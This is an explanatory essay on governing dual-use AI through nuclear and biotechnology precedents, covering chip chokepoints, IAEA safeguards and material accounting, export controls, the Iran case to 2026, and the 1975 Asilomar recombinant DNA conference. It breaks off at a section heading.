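# Nuclear and biotechnology precedents for governing dual-use AI

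## The two precedents and the question they raise about AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear technology and biotechnology when they ask how governments might control a powerful new technology. Nuclear fission is used in both power stations and atomic bombs. The laboratory methods used to modify a virus for vaccine research can also be used to make a more dangerous virus. Governments have tried since 1945 to limit nuclear weapons while keeping nuclear power, and biologists and governments have dealt with genetic engineering since the 1970s. The two fields ended up with quite different kinds of control, largely because the technologies depend on different things.

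Nuclear technology and biotechnology are both dual-use: they serve beneficial purposes and can also do serious harm. People who develop or share such a technology for good reasons may also make it possible for someone else to do harm with it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is" and gives the example of a system that searches software for weaknesses, which helps both the defender who repairs them and the attacker who breaks in. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis calls it a "really hard conundrum" to give the technology to people who would cure diseases while keeping it from those who would misuse it.

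A government facing such a hazard can try to control four things: materials, equipment, knowledge and conduct. Materials are the substances a project consumes or transforms, such as uranium, and equipment is the machines it uses. Knowledge includes published findings, designs and computer code as well as practical skill. Conduct is what people do with all of these, and the usual ways to shape it are laws, licences, funding conditions and treaties. Guards can lock up materials, inspectors can weigh them, and customs officers can stop a machine from leaving the country. Knowledge is harder to control because nobody can recall a paper that thousands of people have read. Rules of conduct can apply even where there is no physical object to control, but they work only if people obey them or someone monitors compliance. Control is easiest where there is a chokepoint, an essential input that few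 suppliers control.

Nuclear governance relies chiefly on controlling materials. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, but a bomb also needs fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In practice that means uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and both are hard to obtain. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share, which is called enrichment, takes an industrial plant. Plutonium is made in reactors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check those accounts. Supplier countries also restrict exports of specialised equipment.

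Biotechnology governance relies chiefly on rules about conduct. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and ordinary hospitals and universities have much of the equipment for working with them, so biotechnology has no counterpart to the nuclear enrichment plant. The main restraints on risky work are safety rules that biologists began to write for themselves in the 1970s and funding agencies that pay only for research that follows such rules. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons outright but has no inspectors. Some governments license the laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens, but controls on material matter much less than they do in the nuclear case.

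### How an AI model comes to exist

An AI developer uses chips, data and algorithms to build a model. The chips are specialised processors, and a leading developer links many thousands of them in a data centre. The data are mostly text, images and computer code. The algorithms are the procedures that determine the model's structure and how it learns.

Training combines the three. A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers. The chips feed it a stretch of text, compute its prediction of what comes next, measure the error, and adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over trillions of words, and developers usually then train the model further on tasks, with feedback on its answers. The final numbers are the model weights. Compute is the processing power used in this process, and engineers measure training compute in floating-point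 operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication.

To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and sends in a question, and the chips compute an answer. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but serving millions of people at once also takes many chips. The weights are a computer file, which a company can either publish or keep on its own servers while selling access to the answers. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model, though many people say "open source". Hassabis told Perrigo that once a model is open source, "the whole world can use it for anything". Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and train it further without asking permission.

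Training is the step in AI development that most resembles enriching uranium. It is a large, expensive, physical undertaking that needs a lot of electricity and turns common inputs into something rare. Describing an algorithm in a paper is more like publishing a recipe, because the reader still needs the means to carry it out. Releasing a model's weights goes further than either, because the developer can send the finished product to others over the internet and still keep a full copy. Chips are more like an enrichment plant's machines than its uranium, because they can be reused after a training run, whereas the plant uses up its uranium feed.

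### How the two comparisons entered AI policy

Scholars compared AI with nuclear weapons well before the general public did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of the earliest, from 2015, studies the physicist Leó Szilárd, who, before the atomic bomb existed, tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret.

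The comparison reached legislators in May 2023, when Sam Altman, head of the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* treats his testimony as part of a wider habit of invoking nuclear history. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described what such a body would do for AI. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deploy their models. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then impose it. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI thought the idea might be workable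 because an outside body could track compute and energy use, much as nuclear governance relies on monitoring a physical input.

Hassabis made a similar suggestion in an interview with The Guardian later in 2023. He wanted to begin with a scientific panel like the one that reports on climate change, then add an international research laboratory, "and then maybe there's some kind of equivalent one day of the IAEA", as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* instead proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Developers would submit their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers an agency like the US aviation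 regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Two of the most prominent company heads now cite domestic regulators of finance and aviation as models, while the nuclear comparison is still made around the United Nations. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported in September that a candidate for secretary-general wants AI regulated like nuclear weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, apparently does not favor this approach. He spoke out against global control of AI in an interview that July, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

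The biological comparison came to AI through Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists met there in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces from different organisms. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers to the same centre. They agreed on 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk, but had no means of enforcing them. They borrowed the biologists' method, in which experts bind themselves before governments do. A year later Brundage and colleagues asked AI researchers to consider other practices from dual-use fields, such as assessing the risk of a finding before publishing it. Some writers cite both the nuclear and biological precedents. In its 2023 proposal, OpenAI names synthetic biology alongside nuclear energy, and Robinson and Üzümcü (2026),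 in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that the world has already governed.

### Two claims about control

People who favour the nuclear model point to chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Hatz, argue that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is tangible and comes through a concentrated supply chain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) opposes this model but acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, that TSMC depends on machines from a single manufacturer, ASML, and that NVIDIA dominates chip design. If training a dangerous model requires thousands of such chips, then counting and licensing them might do for AI roughly what counting uranium and plutonium does for bombs.

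The rival claim is that AI capabilities spread as knowledge and code, so controlling chips gives only partial and temporary control over AI. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only when its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. On this view, chips do not meet that condition. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced NVIDIA chips into China on a large scale, Chinese manufacturers have every incentive to catch up, and better algorithms improve performance without better hardware. AI's usefulness also rises by degrees, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position. A freely available model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, in which case restricting the best chips would miss most of the uses that matter.

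I the essay's contrast between copyable knowledge and "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" there is a weak step.

Uranium ore is found in many countries, but enriched uranium is scarce because few states could build and run the enrichment plants. This artificial bottleneck has lasted for decades, so the bottleneck in AI chips could also last, even though it is artificial too. The chip bottleneck would fail if rivals caught up quickly, or if finished models leaked faster than anyone could restrict the making of new ones.

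The two claims can both be partly true. Brundage and colleagues made both in 2018, observing that AI hardware may be costly for attackers to obtain but software and scientific findings are much easier to get, and that other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that today's AI hacking abilities, along with graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control within 18 months. His warning is compatible with a real chokepoint at training, but it implies that the chokepoint only delays the spread of these capabilities. How long it delays them is an empirical question.

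### Five tests

Which claim fits AI better depends on whether there is a scarce input, whether outsiders can detect that input, whether the end product can be copied, whether peaceful and dangerous uses look different, and whether states agree on the danger.

The clearest difference between nuclear technology and biology is that building a bomb requires scarce fissile material, while microbiology requires little that is rare. For AI, the scarce input could be advanced chips. Whether they constrain AI as fissile material constrains bomb-making depends on how many chips a dangerous capability requires, how fast that number falls as algorithms improve, and how long the few suppliers keep their lead.

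An input's scarcity is of little use to inspectors if they cannot find it, and chips, unlike fissile material, do not give off radiation. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues concede this limit on the comparison. Hatz also cites a more hopeful 2023 study by Baker, which argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as the nuclear checks that have succeeded, if negotiators concentrate on hardware and engineers develop the methods ahead of time.

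AI seems to differ most from nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied. Each additional kilogram of plutonium takes more reactor time and chemical processing. A pathogen multiplies by itself, though someone has to keep it alive and know how to handle it. A model's weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, and according to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues find no direct nuclear parallel for the risk of releasing them. It is still unclear how much harm someone could do with a copy of the weights but few chips to run it on.

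Distinguishability means how easily an outsider can tell peaceful from dangerous use. Uranium offers a number to measure: a few percent of uranium-235 suits most power reactors, and weapons call for about 90 percent. AI offers nothing so neat, and Brundage and colleagues remark that a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. But the nuclear line was never as sharp as people now remember. Most proliferation crises, Röhrlich writes, turned on opposing views of where it ran, and states had to negotiate the thresholds. That makes the contrast with AI one of degree, though to my

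ind still a large one.

Agreement among states may be the hardest to judge. AI Frontiers credits the nuclear regime to a unique global consensus about the danger, which the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made vivid, and AI has had no such event. Hassabis said in early 2025 that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them and that agreement was getting harder. Axios (2025) noted that the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement at the AI summit in Paris that week. By September 2026 AI was a central topic at the UN General Assembly, but states were still not united. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute records that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

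The nuclear consensus also took time to form. Several people who shaped the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent the spread of the bomb, and the IAEA opened only in 1957. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 persuaded world leaders to stop that spread.

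## How nuclear controls count and restrict fissile material

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first American plan for controlling atomic energy. It would have abolished national nuclear industries and had an international authority own or manage every dangerous step, from the uranium mine to the enrichment plant. The idea came from a group of officials and scientists who had studied the alternatives that spring and did not think inspection would be enough. They reasoned that inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with a lawful enrichment plant, but if only the authority could run one, any other plant would be a breach as soon as someone found it. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own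 bombs only at the end, once the authority was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

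The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires much less. Each country keeps its own reactors and may even build its own enrichment plant, as long as inspectors can check what goes in and out. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

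Access to nuclear technology gave governments a real incentive to accept inspections. President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953 to share nuclear materials and know-how. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, judges that the programme probably sped up proliferation but also produced much of the system that now restrains it. Governments also had a more selfish reason to let inspectors in, since the same inspectors would visit their neighbours.

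So national enrichment remained lawful and the Security Council veto remained in place, though Baruch had tried to end both. Much of the later trouble comes from one or the other.

### Declaring, measuring and sealing

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on the country, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Each country also gives the IAEA design information for its facilities, so that inspectors know where the pipes run and where material could leave. The original rule normally let a government wait until 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material. A stricter version, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the government decides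 to build. Inspectors then visit to check whether the plant matches the drawings.

The operator of a nuclear site accounts for its fissile material by dividing the site into areas, measuring whatever crosses from one area to another, and taking a physical inventory, usually once a year. The national authority forwards the accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors compare them with the plant's own records, count containers, weigh a random selection, and use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to check that the contents match the labels. These independent measurements are meant to catch falsified accounts. Thefts too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement error are much harder to detect.

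The IAEA relies on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows the inspector at the next visit whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. A camera over a pond of spent reactor fuel records any movement of the heavy casks that a thief would need to remove the fuel. If the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors do not need to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it is hard to rebuild after a break.

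Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, worded according to how much its inspectors could see. For a state with only the basic agreement, it can conclude at most that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. Three states with nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular items. The five recognised weapon states accept them only at facilities they select. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports conclusions for both groups that cover only those items and facilities. These nuclear-armed states therefore get the lightest inspection, which other states have resented since 1968.

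If the inspectors cannot verify a state's accounts, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The board has 35 member countries, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear industries, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and individual governments then have to carry out the sanctions.

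### How much material, and how soon

IAEA inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide what size of loss to look for. The agency's glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235. These figures include an allowance for material lost in processing a bomb's components, and the glossary warns against confusing them with critical masses. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg of plutonium.

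The IAEA also sets timeliness goals, which fix how soon it hopes to notice that a significant quantity has gone.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has all the secret workshops it needs, has rehearsed the process on substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear component. On those assumptions, spent fuel takes one to three months to convert because the plutonium must first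 be extracted, while plutonium metal takes about seven to ten days. A well-prepared state with a stock of plutonium metal could therefore finish its bomb between monthly inspections, even if they took place on schedule.

### The balance and its errors

At a power station the accounting is fairly easy. Fuel arrives as numbered assemblies, and an inspector can count them (counting computer chips would resemble this task). It gets difficult where the material is a liquid, a powder or a gas, above all in reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract the plutonium. There the accountant has to measure, and no two measurements agree perfectly. At the end of the period the operator works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

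MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect instruments and no theft, the unexplained difference between recorded and measured material would be zero. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, has reproduced the 2007 figures for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The plant opened the year with 737 kg of plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg (which counts as a receipt), shipped none, and closed with 2,612 kg. Known causes such as waste and nuclear loss explain part of the gap of about 5 kg, leaving under 3 kg unexplained.

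That looks reassuring, but a small remainder is weaker evidence than it seems, as a larger example shows. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Rokkasho's designers intended, and that its measurements carry an overall error of 1 percent. The standard deviation of the MUF, which measures how widely the result scatters by chance, is then

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities. In an honest year the MUF would land more than 80 kg from zero about one time in three. An inspector has to pick a level at which to raise the alarm, and if one false alarm in twenty honest years is tolerable, the level comes out at about 132 kg. Now let someone steal 8 kg. The expected MUF moves from zero to 8 kg, and the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 6. For a 95 percent chance of catching the thief at that alarm level, the loss would have to be around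 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs. To catch the loss of a single bomb's worth with the same confidence, the plant would need to measure its whole throughput to within about 0.03 percent.

Operators can improve on this by calculating the material balance more often. A monthly balance covers about 667 kg, and if the error stays at 1 percent, the standard deviation drops to just under 7 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg in one month would then set off an alarm about a third of the time, but there would be twelve chances of a false alarm each year. Theft of a small amount every month would still be hard to detect. Repeating measurements also doesn't reduce every error, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time.

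CNIC's *Data* on Japan's plutonium stocks for 2004 treats some imbalance as inevitable in any plant that handles large amounts, and British experience supports this. The Huddersfield Examiner's *Plant loses plutonium* reported that the accounts at Sellafield, Britain's main reprocessing site, were 30 kg short, after a shortfall of 19 kg in 2003. A company spokeswoman attributed the gap to complex measuring procedures and called it "a book figure". She was probably right, but the theft of nearly four significant quantities would have produced the same entry in the accounts.

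Around 1980 the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that measurement uncertainty in large plants might hide the diversion of significant quantities of fissile material. The IAEA has responded with surveillance, using cameras, seals, sensors on tanks and pipes, and, at the largest plants, inspectors who are there around the clock. Knowing exactly how much plutonium is in a building matters less if none can leave unobserved, but surveillance protects only the exits that somebody thought of. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that governments should forbid commercial reprocessing and large enrichment plants unless they have highly credible assurances against significant diversions. Baruch's advisers took a similar view in 1946.

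### Restricting who can make it

Export controls help limit the number of the most sensitive plants, which matters because these plants are so hard to audit. India prompted the main controls in May 1974 by exploding a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. The test broke no NPT obligation because India had never signed the treaty.

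The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, keep a common list of reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and special materials, and agree to sell them only to buyers who accept safeguards. They also agree to show particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. Each government issues its own export licences, and all members must agree to any change in the rules.

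Many developing countries regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a club of rich states going back on the NPT's promise of peaceful technology. They have a point, since a state can meet every treaty obligation and still be unable to buy a centrifuge. The group has also bent its rules for diplomatic reasons. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. This allowed India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, to buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

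### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, had declared the fuel for its research reactors, and the IAEA regularly confirmed that it was all there. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors with far wider powers discovered a large secret programme that used undeclared material. Some of the work had taken place at the same site as the declared fuel. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the 1940s and then dropped as inefficient. Export officials were hardly watching for it. Iraq had also bought centrifuge parts and know-how from European firms.

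In 1992 the suppliers added a second list, of items such as precision machine tools and special alloys that have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make centrifuges and bombs. They also began to require safeguards on all nuclear activities in the buyer's country, not only on the item sold. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which a state may sign in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol reports on its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, nuclear exports and research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can ask to enter places outside the declared list at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth to check for microscopic particles of enriched uranium.

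Once a country has a protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude, after a long review, that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any it might not have declared. By about 2021 the IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. It also complained that funding had not kept up with the work. The protocol remains voluntary, and governments with a lot to hide have little reason to sign it.

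The export controls had a different weakness, which was that buyers could order parts from countries that export officials paid little attention to. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that served the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered components from workshops in such countries, including a factory in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western agencies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its programme and handed over materials that included drawings of a bomb.

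In April 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to have export controls and to make it a crime to help private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A. Q. Khan's sale of enrichment designs and equipment is the closest case in nuclear history to a leak of copyable knowledge. It shows that designs can spread widely but that buyers need much else besides. Iran and North Korea went on to build working enrichment plants, while Libya spent years buying Khan's equipment and never produced a useful amount of enriched uranium.

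Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but enforcement failed to stop it from building a bomb. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. When they asked to examine two sites that seemed to hold the waste, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002 over American charges of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council has since imposed sanctions many times. The treaty still lets any member leave on three months' notice, so a state can build up its nuclear industry as a member in good standing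 and then withdraw. Several governments have proposed requiring such a state to return what it obtained for peaceful use, but the members have never agreed to this.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran kept an enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Iran could argue that under the old 180-day rule it was not yet obliged to report the plant. Inspections followed, then a report to the Security Council in 2006 and several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept close monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. From then on, according to the IAEA, inspectors could not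 enter the workshops that make and test centrifuges.

Inspectors could still count uranium well. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. That included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, far above what power reactors use, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The 60 percent material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of ten bombs. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* adds that Iran would have to enrich the material further.

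On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A new arrangement for inspections was signed in Cairo in September. On 19 November the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, but Iran declared the arrangement void the next day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

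The latest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, describes almost no access to Iran's nuclear sites. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but by then seventeen months had passed without one. The report also covers an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as not knowing the plant's "exact location" or whether it holds nuclear material. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived the attacks.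 The agency had earlier seen regular traffic in satellite pictures of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of it.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections under threat of attack. It has also asked for assurances that what inspectors learn will stay confidential, and objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Whatever Iran's motives, its complaint reflects a real weakness of safeguards, because a declaration lists precisely where a country keeps its most valuable nuclear assets. Other governments will have noticed that the June 2025 attacks damaged seven of the declared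 facilities that held nuclear material. The attacks wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended an account of its nuclear material that had been accurate to within a few kilograms.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) defended this as required by the IAEA's statute and necessary for the board's credibility. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council, a power that Baruch wanted to abolish. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore calls action unlikely. Grossi appealed to the Council in person in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and still had no access to the bombed sites in November.

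A dispute between the United States and Iran also helped deadlock the NPT's review conference, where members take stock of the treaty, normally every five years. The conference closed on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

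The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", while Russia's foreign ministry saw no tragedy in it, RIA Novosti reported. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional quarrel take over, as happened in 2015 and 2022. The problem may be broader. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which are all the parts of the treaty's bargain. The treaty remains in force whatever the conferences produce, and inspectors continue to work in most of the world.

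### Why so few states built the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy, arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever built them. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine: the five recognised weapon states, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The controls can't be credited with the whole difference, because Kennedy's number was a warning in a political argument and nobody can say how many nuclear-armed countries there would have been without the NPT.

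The spread of nuclear weapons slowed after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, which is some evidence that the controls work. Six states had the bomb by then, twenty-five years after Hiroshima, counting Israel, which has never admitted to it. Only four more have built one in the fifty-six years since. Of these, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea left before its first test. Apart from the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, no member in good standing has tested one. A sceptic would answer that we should expect this if most of the countries that signed did not want the bomb anyway.

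Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could make or acquire nuclear weapons, so a lack of fissile material cannot be what holds all of them back. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities, much of it stored in Britain and France. Its alliance with the United States and its public's horror of nuclear weapons more likely explain its restraint. West Germany also had an American security guarantee. Sweden had no such guarantee and did serious work towards a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, but decided that it would be safer without one.

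In other cases, controls and alliances worked together. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and Taiwan was working on plutonium at around the same time. The United States made both stop. It could threaten to withdraw its protection and to cut off their supply of reactor technology and fuel. It knew what to object to partly because an attempt to acquire a reprocessing plant is conspicuous.

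The controls seem to have mattered most for governments that wanted a bomb and had no powerful ally to restrain them. Iraq and Libya both spent heavily for years, had to buy parts in secret or fall back on outdated methods, and had no weapon when war or diplomacy ended their programmes. The controls delayed these programmes rather than stopping them, and the delay was useful only because other governments used the time to intervene. Pakistan and North Korea faced similar obstacles but still built weapons.

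Inspection also let countries that had decided against the bomb prove it. Argentina and Brazil had each run an enrichment programme outside safeguards while watching the other. In 1991, when both had civilian governments, they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's uranium. South Africa joined the NPT the same year, and IAEA inspectors had to go through years of production records from its enrichment plant to satisfy themselves that it had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

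## How biologists and their funders restrict risky experiments

Genetic engineering required no scarce material that could be counted, so the biologists who first worried about it could only restrict which experiments people did and how carefully they did them. From July 1974 to June 1976 they managed this without laws, inspectors or government rules.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

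In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the altered bacteria might escape and carry the virus's genes into people. Berg joined the pieces of DNA in a test tube but put off inserting them into the bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler way to make recombinant DNA and have bacteria copy it, which would soon allow many more laboratories to do such work.

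In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in Science asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not naturally carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria copy. The signatories admitted they were guessing at the danger, since hardly any data existed. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

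As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. Berg and his co-signatories were among the few people who could do the experiments, so the pause they asked for also restricted their own work. Most of the other specialists knew one another and would have heard about a breach, and nearly all the Americans depended on NIH grants. The pause was also short, which made it easier to observe.

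About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They argued for three days. Watson had changed his mind and wanted the restrictions lifted, while some virologists, who were used to handling dangerous microbes, thought the bacterial geneticists were careless. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed that researchers use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the last evening the lawyers explained how large the damages might be if an experiment made someone ill, which seems to have made the scientists take the decision more seriously. The next day nearly everyone supported a statement that most work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait.

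### Matching containment to estimated risk

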